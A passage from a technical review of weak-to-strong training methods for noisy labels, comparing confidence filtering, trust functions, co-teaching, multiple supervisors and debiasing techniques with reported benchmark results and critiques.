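Each increase in the threshold made the labels more accurate, but it did not always make the students more accurate. With Llama 3, requiring all ten solutions to agree left the student less accurate than its supervisor, which scored 23.8%. This filter had lowered the average difficulty of the training problems from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share from counting and probability from 10.8% to 4.3%. With DeepSeek, every threshold from 60% up did worse than no filter. A threshold that works for one pair of models can therefore do worse than no filter for another, and it would be hard to choose a threshold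 without correct test answers.

The second stage raised the best Llama 3 result on MATH from 34.4% to 35.2%, a difference of four problems out of 500. Shi and colleagues describe the improvement from this stage as consistent, but for Llama 3 on MATH, only four of the 15 threshold combinations they tried beat the first-stage student it started from.

The evidence is better on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where all 16 Llama 3 combinations improved from the first stage to the second. Accuracy was 75.2% with naive training, 80.3% after the first stage and 81.5% after the second, compared with 80.4% for training on correct labels. When the researchers kept all the student's answers in the second stage, accuracy stayed the same or fell, so the second filter is necessary. With DeepSeek, accuracy was 62.4% with naive training, 71.1% after the first stage and 72.9% after the second,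 while training on correct labels gave 75.7%.

Most of the gain thus comes from filtering, and restoring the hard problems adds a little more. The gains over naive training are among the largest for any method that uses only weak labels, but they come from the settings with the highest test accuracy among many tried. The supervisors were also ready-made instruction-tuned models, so their solutions may have taught the students a useful way of working as well as the answers. That could explain why some students beat the strong ceiling, which should be impossible if the labels differed only in accuracy.

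On SciQ, the science questions from the earlier tests, the gains were much smaller. With Qwen-1.8B supervising Qwen-14B, naive training reached 88.6%, the first stage 89.4% and the second stage 89.7%, while the ceiling was 93.5%. PGR rose from 0.50 to 0.61.

### Neighbours in the student's representation space

The student's representations might help identify mistakes that the supervisor makes confidently, which can't be found from the supervisor's confidence alone. Pretraining may have placed inputs with the same correct answer close together, even where the supervisor labels them differently. If so, a label that differs from the labels of most nearby inputs is suspect.

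*A Topological Filter for Learning with Label Noise* (2020) introduced TopoFilter, which builds a graph linking each example to its nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. Within each labeled class, it keeps the largest connected component, meaning the largest group of examples joined by chains of links. The other examples in the class are probably mislabeled. It also removes examples inside the group if too few of their neighbours share their label. In the original method, the network continues to train on the selected examples, which changes the feature space and therefore the next selection.

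EleutherAI tested TopoFilter and two simpler filters on the same pair of models as the confidence loss. The simpler filters used probes, small classifiers that predict the weak label from the student's middle-layer activations, taken before fine-tuning. One probe based its prediction on the labels of the 50 nearest examples, and the other was a logistic regression. The team removed the 10% of training examples on which the probe disagreed most strongly with the weak label, and trained the student on the rest. TopoFilter removed the same share, except on seven datasets where its first step had already removed more.

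All three filters did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training. Training the student on the probes' predictions instead of the weak labels did no better. As classifiers, the probes did poorly on many datasets and only occasionally beat the fine-tuned student. Changing the layers and settings did not clearly help. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already elicit nearly everything the student learned about these tasks in pretraining, though it cautions that larger models might behave differently.

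The share of labels removed limits how much the filter could have improved accuracy. If a supervisor is 70% accurate and every removed label is wrong, removing 10% of the labels raises the accuracy of the rest to 77.8%. If only half the removed labels are wrong, it rises to 72.2%. If the supervisor's mistakes are systematic, the filter can make the labels worse. Suppose the correct answer to a group of similar long questions is yes, but the supervisor labels 80% of them no. A typical question then has about 40 neighbours labeled no and 10 labeled yes. The wrong labels agree with most of their neighbours, so the filter keeps them and removes the correct ones.

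The probes were trained on the same weak labels they were supposed to check, so they could detect isolated mistakes, which naive training already tends to average out, but not a mistake that the supervisor makes throughout a region of the representation space.

### Predictors trained on correct answers

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses correct answers from another dataset to help predict when the student's own answer is right. The student, which is the strong model, first answers questions from that dataset with four examples in the prompt. It then trains to predict which of its answers were correct. On the target task, the student trains on its own answer instead of the weak label if the predicted probability that its answer is correct exceeds 0.8.

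The remaining weak labels move slightly towards those of similar examples:

new label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × weighted average label in the batch.

The average gives more weight to examples with similar representations, and includes the student's own answers where the method treats them as reliable. A weak label of 0.2 with an average of 0.9 becomes 0.27, so this step adjusts labels but reverses only the most uncertain ones.

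On this testbed, the selective method raised average PGR by 0.19 over naive training, compared with 0.07 for the best of the losses in the previous section.

| Supervisor and dataset | Naive accuracy | Selective accuracy | Naive PGR | Selective PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 77.9% | 83.3% | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 65.9% | 68.6% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 72.0% | 75.1% | 0.21 | 0.35 |
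| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 88.1% | 90.6% | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 80.9% | 83.4% | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 81.4% | 83.9% | 0.21 | 0.45 |

This is the only method in that comparison that beat naive training in all six cases by a clear margin. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, removing the predictor lowered PGR to 0.63, 0.31 and 0.21 on the three datasets, which eliminated the whole gain on CosmosQA. The choice of labeled dataset mattered less, since predictors trained on commonsense or science questions both helped on BoolQ, a reading comprehension dataset.

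### Trust functions

Uzunoğlu and colleagues apply the same idea to the supervisor. Their trust function is a small neural network that estimates the probability that a weak label is correct. Its input is the supervisor's last-layer activations at the final token of the supervisor's answer. Earlier research found that such activations can indicate whether an answer is right even when the model's stated confidence doesn't.

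The procedure has four steps:

1. The supervisor answers questions from a labeled source dataset, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
2. The trust function learns to predict these marks from the hidden states.
3. The supervisor labels the target dataset, and the trust function scores each label.
4. The student trains on the highest-scoring labels.

For multiple-choice questions, the source was MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and the targets were five other benchmarks. Each method selected the same number of labels, at most 2,000 per benchmark. The simpler confidence filter selected the labels the supervisor rated most probable. A variant first added five example questions and answers to the supervisor's prompt. The table shows the average accuracy (%) of students larger than their supervisors.

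| Supervisor and student | Untrained | Naive | Confidence | Confidence, five examples | Trust function | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B, 7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 69.2 | 72.0 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| OLMo2 1B, 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 77.9 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 1.7B | 69.1 | 74.0 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 4B | 72.0 | 78.5 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 8B | 77.3 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
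| Qwen3 0.6B, 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 86.5 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

Naive training barely improved OLMo2 13B, but the trust function brought it within 0.3 points of training on correct labels, raising recovery from 0.12 to 0.96 and PGR from 0.83 to 0.99. With Qwen3, naive training recovered 76% to 87% of the improvement available from correct labels. The trust function recovered nearly all the rest, but this added only 1.0 to 1.5 points of accuracy. It beat the confidence filter with five examples by 0.1 to 0.6 points.

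Results for OLMo2 13B also differ widely between benchmarks, which the average doesn't show. The next table includes the trust function's AUC for telling correct labels from wrong ones. ARC and OpenBookQA contain science questions, and SocialIQA contains questions about social situations.

| Benchmark | AUC | Untrained | Naive | Trust function | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.996 | 70.2% | 72.6% | 73.2% | 73.0% |
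| ARC-Easy | 0.998 | 84.5% | 88.9% | 91.9% | 92.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.000 | 65.4% | 54.2% | 78.8% | 80.0% |
| SciQ | 0.781 | 86.6% | 90.8% | 92.5% | 90.7% |
| SocialIQA | 0.689 | 62.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 70.3% |

About four-fifths of the average gain over naive training comes from OpenBookQA, where naive training made the student much worse. The gain averages 1.6 points on the other four benchmarks.

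An AUC of almost exactly 1 is suspicious for a predictor that was supposedly not trained on the benchmark. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained on about 100,000 MMLU questions, and MMLU's auxiliary training set has 99,842, according to TensorFlow's *hendrycks_test*. The dataset card in GitCode's *cais mmlu* lists ARC and OBQA, a common abbreviation of OpenBookQA, among that set's sources, and the copy in Hugging Face's *mmmlu* has files named for both benchmarks. If the researchers used this set, the trust function may have been trained on the correct answers to some of the questions whose labels it later filtered.

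Such an overlap would also help explain why the trust function trained on MMLU had an average AUC of 0.92 on the five benchmarks, while trust functions trained on each benchmark's own data reached only 0.82 on held-out questions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute the difference to MMLU's much greater size.

SciQ and SocialIQA are not among the listed sources, so they are a cleaner test. On these two benchmarks, the trust function beat naive training by an average of 1.3 points across the six larger students. It beat the five-example confidence filter by less than half a point, so the method still helps, but much less than the headline result suggests.

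### Mathematics and chess

The mathematics experiments tested whether a trust function can transfer to harder problems. The function was trained on MATH and then used to select answers to Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The students were trained on these answers with reinforcement learning and tested on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3 models.

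| Supervisor and student | Untrained | Naive | Confidence | Trust function | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, 4B | 10.9 | 19.6 | 20.7 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| 1.7B, 8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| 4B, 8B | 18.9 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 27.9 | 28.7 |

The gains over naive training are 2.4, 0.6 and 0.7 points. The 4B student reached 23.3% when trained on answers selected by a public reward model with 72 billion parameters, higher than with either the trust function or the correct labels. The reward model is far larger than the supervisor and specializes in mathematics, so it is hardly a weak source of supervision, but the result shows that hidden states aren't always the best evidence of correctness.

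Reinforcement learning can improve Qwen models at mathematics even when the rewards are wrong, which might inflate every result in the table. Uzunoğlu and colleagues repeated the test with Gemma 3 1B supervising Llama 3.1 8B, a student less prone to this effect. They trained the trust function on GSM8K and used it to select 500 of about 7,500 MATH problems. The student's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 43.0% with naive training and to 41.3% with the confidence filter. It rose to 51.1% with the trust function, close to the 51.7% from training on correct labels. This is the strongest evidence for the method, because the simpler filters failed and the result doesn't depend on the possible overlap with MMLU.

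For chess, the trust function was trained on some puzzles and selected labels on others from the same collection. When OLMo2 1B supervised the 13B model, accuracy was 41.5% with the trust function, 40.7% with the confidence filter, 38.3% with naive training, and 54.5% with correct labels. When Qwen3 0.6B supervised the 14B model, accuracy was 44.1% with the trust function, 38.1% with naive training, and 39.9% with correct labels.

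The filtered labels outperformed ordinary training on correct labels in that last case because the two used different selections of puzzles. The trust function tended to select easier ones. When the researchers replaced its selected labels with the official solutions, accuracy was almost unchanged at 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. Difficulty alone does not explain the advantage, since a random selection with the same mix of difficulties and ordinary weak labels reached only 35.9%.

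### What the correct answers contribute

Both kinds of predictor use correct answers to learn where a model errs, so they can identify confident, systematic mistakes, which no filter based only on weak labels can do reliably. If the supervisor regularly fails on long questions, the labeled data will include long questions that it got wrong, and the trust function can learn the pattern. The limits that Zhu and colleagues proved for learning from noisy labels alone do not apply, because these predictors also use correct answers.

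Naive training is an incomplete baseline because someone with 100,000 correctly answered questions could also fine-tune the student on them directly, then either test it on the target benchmarks or continue training it on the weak labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues don't report this comparison, so we can't tell from their results whether a trust function is the best use of the correct answers. Smaller sets of correct answers give weaker trust functions. On chess, AUC was 0.76 with 100 labeled puzzles, 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000.

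The experiments also used the target task's correct answers to decide how many labels to keep. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, they kept as many labels as there were correct weak labels, up to the limit of 2,000. The correct answers did not influence which labels the filters selected, but a real user would not know the right number to keep.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose choosing the threshold with a small labeled sample from the target task. If *n* sampled labels score above a threshold and a fraction *e* of them are wrong, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the true error rate above that threshold is at most

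*e* + √(log(1/*δ*)/(2*n*)).

The chess experiment used 3,000 labeled puzzles, a *δ* of 0.1 and a maximum error rate of 10%. The lowest threshold that met the limit kept 16.1% of the puzzles, and the actual error rate among these stayed below 10%. But the guarantee applies only to a threshold chosen in advance. With a correction for the 3,000 thresholds tried, the lowest bound on the error rate was 15.1%, so no threshold qualified.

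Someone supervising a model on questions that nobody can answer would have to train the trust function on easier ones. In the mathematics experiments, the trust function still worked on problems much harder than those it had trained on, which is encouraging. But it does not transfer to every task. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied a trust function trained on chess to multiple-choice questions, its AUC fell to 0.56, barely better than chance.

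## Co-teaching and agreement between models

Small-loss selection uses the student's training loss as the reliability score. The student trains on the examples with the lowest current loss and skips the rest. Co-teaching extends this to two students, each of which selects examples for the other.

### Small-loss selection

Small-loss selection relies on neural networks mostly fitting labels that follow a regular pattern early in training and memorizing the exceptions later. Suppose 70 of 100 similar questions are labeled yes and 30 are labeled no. Training on each question also shifts the student's predictions for the others, so the yes majority at first moves all the predictions towards yes. To fit the 30 no labels, the student has to find something that sets those questions apart, which takes longer, and their loss stays high until it does.

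If the 30 labels are random errors, a high loss is a good sign that a label is wrong. *When the Small-Loss Trick is Not Enough* (2024) states the underlying assumption that wrong labels are harder to learn than correct ones. But a correct label on an unusual question can also be hard to learn, and *From Noisy Labels to Intrinsic Structure* (2025) warns that the method may discard correct examples near ambiguous boundaries. A network that selects its own training data can also reinforce its mistakes. If it skips a correct label early, it learns nothing from that label, so the loss may stay high and the network may skip it again.

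### The co-teaching algorithm

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, address this problem by training two networks, A and B, with the same architecture but different random starting weights. For each batch:

1. Both networks compute their loss on every example.
2. Each network selects the fraction *R* of examples on which its own loss is lowest.
3. A trains on the examples B selected, and B trains on the examples A selected.

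The keep-rate *R* shrinks over the first ten passes through the data:

*R* = 1 − *τ* × min(*T*/10, 1),

where *T* is the number of the pass and *τ* is the share of wrong labels, which Han and colleagues assume is known. With 30% wrong labels and batches of 128, each network selects about 124 examples on the first pass, 109 on the fifth and 90 from the tenth onwards. Keeping most of the data at first does little harm because the networks have not yet begun to memorize wrong labels.

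The exchange matters when the two networks make different mistakes. If network A selects a mislabeled example, network B trains on it, but B may still have a high loss on that example and leave it out of the examples it selects for A.

In one of the original tests, Han and colleagues randomly changed half the labels in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Over the last ten of 200 training passes, accuracy averaged 66.1% with ordinary training and 91.3% with co-teaching. A single network that selected its own small-loss examples reached 90.1%, so the second network added only about 1.2 percentage points.

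### Training on disagreements

Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, found that the two networks gradually become alike, until each receives roughly the examples it would have chosen itself. Their method, Co-teaching+, adds a step before the selection that keeps only the examples for which the networks predict different classes. Each network then picks its small-loss examples from this subset and passes them to the other. Because the networks train only where they disagree, they stay different for longer.

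Yu and colleagues also let the keep-rate continue to fall on real-world data, where estimates of the noise rate tend to be inaccurate. If the estimated noise rate is 30%, the keep-rate drops to 70% as before and then falls slowly to 40% by the end of training.

In a yes/no task with hard labels, exactly one network predicts the given label on each example that the disagreement step keeps. A's losses are lowest where A predicts the label and B predicts the opposite, so A mostly passes B examples whose labels contradict B's current answer. If B was right and the weak supervisor wrong, training pushes B towards the supervisor's mistake. The confidence loss, by contrast, protects the student's answers from labels that contradict them.

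### A batch with three wrong labels

Suppose a batch has ten yes/no examples, three of them mislabeled, and the keep-rate is 70%. In one case, the three errors are random. In the other, they are on long questions that the supervisor always gets wrong, and the student has begun to learn that pattern. The hypothetical losses below assume that the student gives the seven correct labels probabilities between 0.65 and 0.95 in both cases. It gives the three wrong labels probabilities of 0.15 to 0.25 in the random case and 0.86 to 0.90 in the other.

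| Example | Label | Loss, random errors | Selected? | Loss, learned pattern | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0.05 | Yes | 0.05 | Yes |
| 2 | Correct | 0.08 | Yes | 0.08 | Yes |
| 3 | Correct | 0.16 | Yes | 0.16 | Yes |
| 4 | Correct | 0.22 | Yes | 0.22 | Yes |
| 5 | Correct | 0.29 | Yes | 0.29 | No |
| 6 | Correct | 0.36 | Yes | 0.36 | No |
| 7 | Correct | 0.43 | Yes | 0.43 | No |
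| 8 | Wrong | 1.39 | No | 0.11 | Yes |
| 9 | Wrong | 1.61 | No | 0.13 | Yes |
| 10 | Wrong | 1.90 | No | 0.15 | Yes |

Selection removes all three wrong labels when the errors are random. But if the student has learned a pattern in the errors, selection keeps the wrong labels and removes three correct ones, so the share of correct labels falls from 70% to 57%. A second student doesn't help if it has learned the same pattern from the same labels.

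Selection could still work before the student picks up the pattern. But a pretrained model may pick it up very quickly, since Zhu found that language models often fitted wrong labels from simple labeling rules faster than correct ones.

Some patterns of label noise are less harmful. Han and colleagues also moved 45% of the labels in each MNIST class to the next class, and co-teaching raised accuracy from 56.5% to 87.6%. The correct label was still the most common one for every digit, so the networks fitted it first. Other results with class-dependent noise vary widely. *Foster Adaptivity and Balance in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) reports that co-teaching beat ordinary training by only 1 point on one version of CIFAR-100 with 40% class-dependent noise, but by 20 points on another.

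### Real errors in a text task

*AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues, 2024) provides the best available test of co-teaching on text with realistic label errors. The dataset contains about 500,000 product titles in 5,692 categories from the online marketplace Allegro. Sellers had listed 15% of the products in the wrong category, and the dataset also includes the right category for each product. The researchers fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on the sellers' labels for ten passes. For comparison, they also trained it on the correct labels after changing 15% of them, either at random or between categories that the model tended to confuse.

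The table shows test accuracy in percent. Self-paced learning here means training a single model and skipping a fixed share of each batch, the examples with the highest loss.

| Method | Random errors | Errors between confusable categories | Sellers' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.97 | 70.75 | 63.71 |
| Self-paced learning | 72.56 | 65.58 | 59.10 |
| Co-teaching | 72.42 | 70.57 | 63.32 |
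| Co-teaching+ | 69.38 | 68.73 | 61.06 |

Co-teaching gained less than half a point on random errors and lost about as much on the sellers' errors. Selection by a single model did slightly better on random errors and far worse on the sellers' errors. The models had learned to make the sellers' mistakes. By the end of training, they repeated the seller's mistake on up to 70% of mislabeled products they had not trained on, compared with close to zero when the errors were random.

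In some specialized categories, more than half of the products had wrong labels. Sellers often list safety shoes as ankle boots, for example, so a model sees few correctly labeled safety shoes and may treat those as the exceptions. Rączkowska and colleagues suspect that discarding examples is especially harmful when there are so many small categories. The yes/no tasks in weak-to-strong testbeds have only two categories, so discarding examples might do less harm there.

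### Two students from the same pretrained model

Co-teaching depends on the two networks making different selection mistakes. Suppose each network fits 30% of the wrong labels well enough to select them. If their mistakes are independent, only 9% of the wrong labels are selected by both. If their mistakes are identical, all 30% are, and co-teaching becomes small-loss selection that uses twice the compute.

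According to Yu and colleagues, the networks differ early in training mainly because of their random starting weights. Two strong students fine-tuned from the same pretrained model start with almost identical weights. They may differ in a new output layer and in the order in which they see the data, but they share the similarities between questions learned in pretraining, so they will probably fit the same labels easily. Nobody seems to have measured this overlap for weak-to-strong students.

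Students from different model families would check each other somewhat more independently. Their selections could reveal mistakes that come from one student's pretraining. However, both would still train on labels from the same supervisor and could learn any simple pattern in its errors.

### Co-teaching in weak-to-strong training

No published work appears to have tested co-teaching on a weak-to-strong benchmark, so its effect there can only be inferred from other settings. It is not among the training changes that EleutherAI reports or the baselines that Wen and colleagues tuned. It would most likely bring a small gain at most, because brief fine-tuning already limits how much the model memorizes random errors, and small-loss selection tends to keep systematic ones. Zhu's tests with BERT, which included co-teaching, also showed only small gains on rule-based errors.

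A direct test of co-teaching would also need a schedule that discards examples much faster. Burns and colleagues trained for at most two passes on their text tasks, and with 30% wrong labels, the original schedule would still keep 94% of the examples on the second pass.

Soft labels cause another problem. With a weak label of 0.7, the cross-entropy is at least 0.61, however well the student fits the label. If the weak label is 0.99 and the student predicts only 0.6, the loss is 0.51. Ranking by loss would favor the second example, so the method would partly filter examples by the supervisor's confidence. Ranking by forward KL divergence would avoid this.

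Choosing the keep-rate also requires an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, argue that small-loss selection with a known noise rate is less practical in this setting, because nobody may know enough to relabel a sample. Even a correct overall rate may not be enough. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which applies co-teaching to astronomical data, points out that the method ranks the whole batch together and ignores differences in noise between classes. If a supervisor rejects correct answers more often than it accepts wrong ones, the method may drop too many examples from one class.

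One method found by the automated search of Wen and colleagues uses training loss differently. It splits the data in two, trains a student on each half and has each student label the other half. It then measures how much the loss on each example falls during training, and moves the labels of the examples whose loss falls least towards 0.5. On chat preferences its PGR was 0.62, well above that of any manually tuned baseline. This is not good evidence for small-loss selection, because an example that the student fits from the start has a low loss that falls little, so the method would soften a label that co-teaching would keep. The new labels from the two students may also account for much of the gain.

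In *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (2026), each network selects examples for the other using its internal representations instead of the small-loss rule.

### Several specialized supervisors

Comparing supervisors may be more informative than comparing students, because supervisors can make different mistakes before any student learns from them. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used agreement between two supervisors as a baseline for their trust functions. Other researchers have combined more than two supervisors.

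Liu and Alahi used specialists as supervisors. On ImageNet, each supervisor was a linear classifier on AlexNet features, and the student was a linear classifier on DINOv2 features. One supervisor covered all 1,000 classes. The others formed groups of two, four and eight, and each specialist in a group covered an equal share of the classes. The student trained on 40,000 images and was tested on 10,000.

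The student first trains on labels from the general supervisor. For each image, the method then picks the specialist whose output is closest to the student's current prediction, and the student trains on that specialist's label. This step repeats with narrower and narrower specialists. Two consistency checks remove doubtful labels. A second student, trained for that specialist's area, must roughly agree with the specialist's label, and the main student must roughly agree with the second student. In the experiments, rough agreement meant a match among the top three classes.

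Using eight specialists and both checks raised PGR by more than 15 points compared with using one supervisor. On DomainNet, which contains images in six styles such as sketches and paintings, six specialists raised PGR by 17 points with hard labels and 14 with soft labels.

Each doubling of the number of specialist supervisors raised label accuracy by more than 5 points when the correct answer determined which specialist to use. Liu and Alahi's own method of assigning specialists achieved about two-thirds of that improvement, and their consistency checks for noisy labels helped further in every setting.

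Part of the improvement on ImageNet, however, comes from the student's own predictions rather than the specialists' knowledge. Because the specialists' classes don't overlap, the method in effect picks the specialist whose group contains the student's predicted class. With eight specialists, this narrows the possible labels from 1,000 classes to 125. The confidence loss uses the student's predictions in much the same way. On DomainNet the specialists differ by image style instead, so this explanation doesn't apply.

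### Combining general supervisors

In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, five supervisors label the same science questions from SciQ. They come from different model families, have about 1 billion parameters each, and are 68.5% to 73.1% accurate. The student, Qwen-7B, trains on 5,000 questions, and its ceiling accuracy is 89.8%.

The simplest way to combine the supervisors is to average the student's cross-entropy over their labels. The Bayesian method has the student output a positive number *α*ₖ for each class *k*, representing the evidence for that class. For a label of class *k*, the main part of the loss is

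log(*α*₁ + … + *α*_c) − log *α*ₖ.

This equals ordinary cross-entropy if the student's probability for class *k* is its share of the total evidence. The method differs by adding a penalty that pulls the student towards uncertainty when its evidence contradicts a label. It can also include a version of the confidence loss.

The table gives accuracy and PGR, averaged over three runs. When a student has several supervisors, its PGR is the average of the scores calculated against each one. The first row averages the results for the five students with one supervisor each, and the second row shows the most accurate of those students. FlyingSquid is an older method that estimates the supervisors' accuracies and correlations without using correct answers.

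| Supervision | Accuracy | PGR | Accuracy with confidence loss | PGR with confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor, average | 80.9% | 0.52 | 82.9% | 0.63 |
| One supervisor, best student | 83.2% | 0.60 | 84.3% | 0.68 |
| Five, averaged loss | 83.2% | 0.64 | 85.3% | 0.75 |
| Five, FlyingSquid | 83.2% | 0.64 | 85.5% | 0.77 |
| Five, Bayesian | 83.1% | 0.63 | 86.6% | 0.83 |

Without the confidence loss, a student trained with the extra supervisors only matches the best single-supervisor student. PGR still rises from 0.60 to 0.64 because the average includes comparisons with less accurate supervisors. The Bayesian method adds nothing here, which is unsurprising because its loss is close to cross-entropy.

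With the confidence loss, averaging over five supervisors adds 1.0 point of accuracy to the best single-supervisor result, and the Bayesian method adds another 1.3. The first gain comes from the extra supervisors and the second from how the method handles their labels. Both gains are somewhat larger than the standard deviations between runs, which were 0.6 to 0.8 points for these results, but each result is an average of only three runs.

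The supervisors' mistakes overlap considerably. Any two of them agree on about 75% of the test questions, which the paper presents as evidence that they complement each other. But models with an average accuracy of 71% would agree on only 59% if their errors were independent. The 75% agreement implies that two supervisors are both wrong on about 16% of the questions, twice the share expected with independent errors. Keeping only the questions on which they agree would raise label accuracy from 71% to 78%, compared with 86% for independent errors.

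### Agreement among supervisors and neighbours

*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) combines agreement between supervisors with a check on similar examples. It trains a process reward model, which grades the individual steps of an argument, on arguments about how switching off one gene affects another. Qwen3-32B judges each step under three different prompts. Smaller Qwen3 models also continue the argument from that step several times, and label the step correct if enough continuations reach the right final answer. The student, Qwen3-4B, trains on the majority vote of these labels.

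Each step gets two reliability scores. The first is 1 minus the variance of its labels, so it is 1 if all the sources agree and 0.75 if they split evenly. The second is the average of the first score over the 20 most similar steps. The method sorts steps into four groups by whether each score is high or low, then selects training examples as evenly as possible across the groups rather than keeping only the labels with the most agreement.

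Chan and colleagues tested the trained model by having it choose the best of eight arguments. Using all the label sources instead of one prompt raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 66.9% to 68.5% across four cell types. On the one cell type held out from training, training on all 351,000 examples gave about 62% with a single source and 64.0% with all the sources. Training on a selected 100,000 examples gave about 64.5%.

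Extra sources thus account for most of the gain, and selection mainly reduces the amount of training data. When another model wrote the arguments, selection lowered the score from 70.6% to 69.7% or 68.4%, depending on the similarity measure. On a different biology task, selection raised the score from 87.4% to about 89%.

These experiments also use stronger supervision than most weak-to-strong work does. Every label source has access to the correct final answer, and the Qwen3-32B judge is eight times the size of the student.

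## Debiasing methods for errors that follow a pattern

Debiasing methods assume that a shortcut, an easily learned feature that isn't part of the task, predicts most of the labels, and they try to keep the model from relying on it. Noisy-label methods instead treat wrong labels as exceptions to a correct pattern.

Burns and colleagues consider weak labels biased in this sense because the errors reflect what the supervisor cannot do. They describe weak-to-strong training as a particularly difficult debiasing problem, since the bias is unknown. A further difficulty is that most debiasing research assumes the labels are correct even on the minority of examples where a shortcut fails, whereas a weak supervisor that relies on the shortcut mislabels those examples.

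### Opposite rules for high-loss examples

Waterbirds is a standard debiasing benchmark in which a model classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds. In about 95% of the training photographs, waterbirds appear over water and landbirds over land, so a model can do well by using only the background. Only the other 5%, where the bird and background don't match, provide evidence that the label depends on the bird.

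Suppose a model has learned to predict the bird from the background with 95% confidence, and waterbirds and landbirds are equally common. In one set of 1,000 photographs, every label is correct but 50 birds appear on the wrong background. In another set of 1,000, every background is typical but 50 randomly chosen labels are wrong. The model has the same losses on both sets. Small-loss selection, the rule behind co-teaching, discards the 50 high-loss examples, but many debiasing methods give them extra weight.

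| | 50 unusual backgrounds, all labels correct | 50 wrong labels, all backgrounds typical |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each of the 950 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Loss on each of the 50 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Result of discarding the 50 | Background predicts every label | Every label is correct |
| Result of giving the 50 a weight of 19 | Background no longer predicts the label | Half the total weight is on wrong labels |

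Each rule works on one set and does harm on the other, and the loss alone is not enough to identify which set a rule is being applied to.

### Group-robust training

If developers know the shortcut, they can divide the data into groups, such as waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) then minimizes the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

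loss = max over groups *g* of (average loss on group *g*).

Group DRO trains the model to reduce the loss of whichever group has the highest average loss. If the average losses of the four Waterbirds groups are 0.02, 0.05, 0.9 and 1.1, it reduces the last group's loss until another group's loss is higher, whereas ordinary training mostly fits the two large groups. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, points out that group DRO needs a group label for every training example and can overfit small groups.

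With weak labels, a group can also have a high loss because the supervisor is wrong about it. Suppose a supervisor mislabels every long question and a well-pretrained student starts out answering most of them correctly. The long questions then have the highest loss, so group DRO pushes the student hardest to copy the mistakes.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a method that needs no group labels for the training data:

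1. Train a model in the ordinary way, but stop before it memorizes the exceptions.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second model on all the data, with extra copies of the misclassified examples.

Learning from Failure, an earlier method, trains a biased model and a debiased model side by side. The biased model uses generalized cross-entropy. Because this loss discounts unlikely labels, the model relies more heavily on the shortcut. The debiased model then gives each example the weight

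biased model's loss / (biased model's loss + debiased model's loss).

An example with losses of 3.0 and 1.0 gets a weight of 0.75, and one with losses of 0.05 and 0.45 gets 0.1.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues compared these methods on Waterbirds and three other datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. In MultiNLI, it is to decide how one sentence relates to another, and the shortcut is negation words, which suggest a contradiction. In CivilComments, it is to recognize toxic comments, and the shortcut is mentions of demographic groups. The table gives accuracy in the worst group, with average accuracy in brackets, both in percent.

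| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6 (97.3) | 47.2 (95.6) | 67.9 (82.4) | 57.4 (92.6) |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 (91.2) | 77.2 (85.1) | 70.2 (80.8) | 58.8 (92.5) |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 (93.3) | 81.1 (88.0) | 72.6 (78.6) | 69.3 (91.1) |
| Group DRO | 91.4 (93.5) | 88.9 (92.9) | 77.7 (81.4) | 69.9 (88.9) |

Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO. But it lowered average accuracy by 1.5 to 7.6 points, presumably because the shortcut gives the right answer for most test examples. PGR is normally calculated from average accuracy, so a method that makes a student less biased could also lower its PGR.

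The first model was surprisingly good at finding examples from the worst group. On Waterbirds, that group made up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the misclassified examples, and the model misclassified 87.5% of the group. The specific examples hardly mattered, since worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points when the researchers replaced each misclassified example with a random one from the same group.

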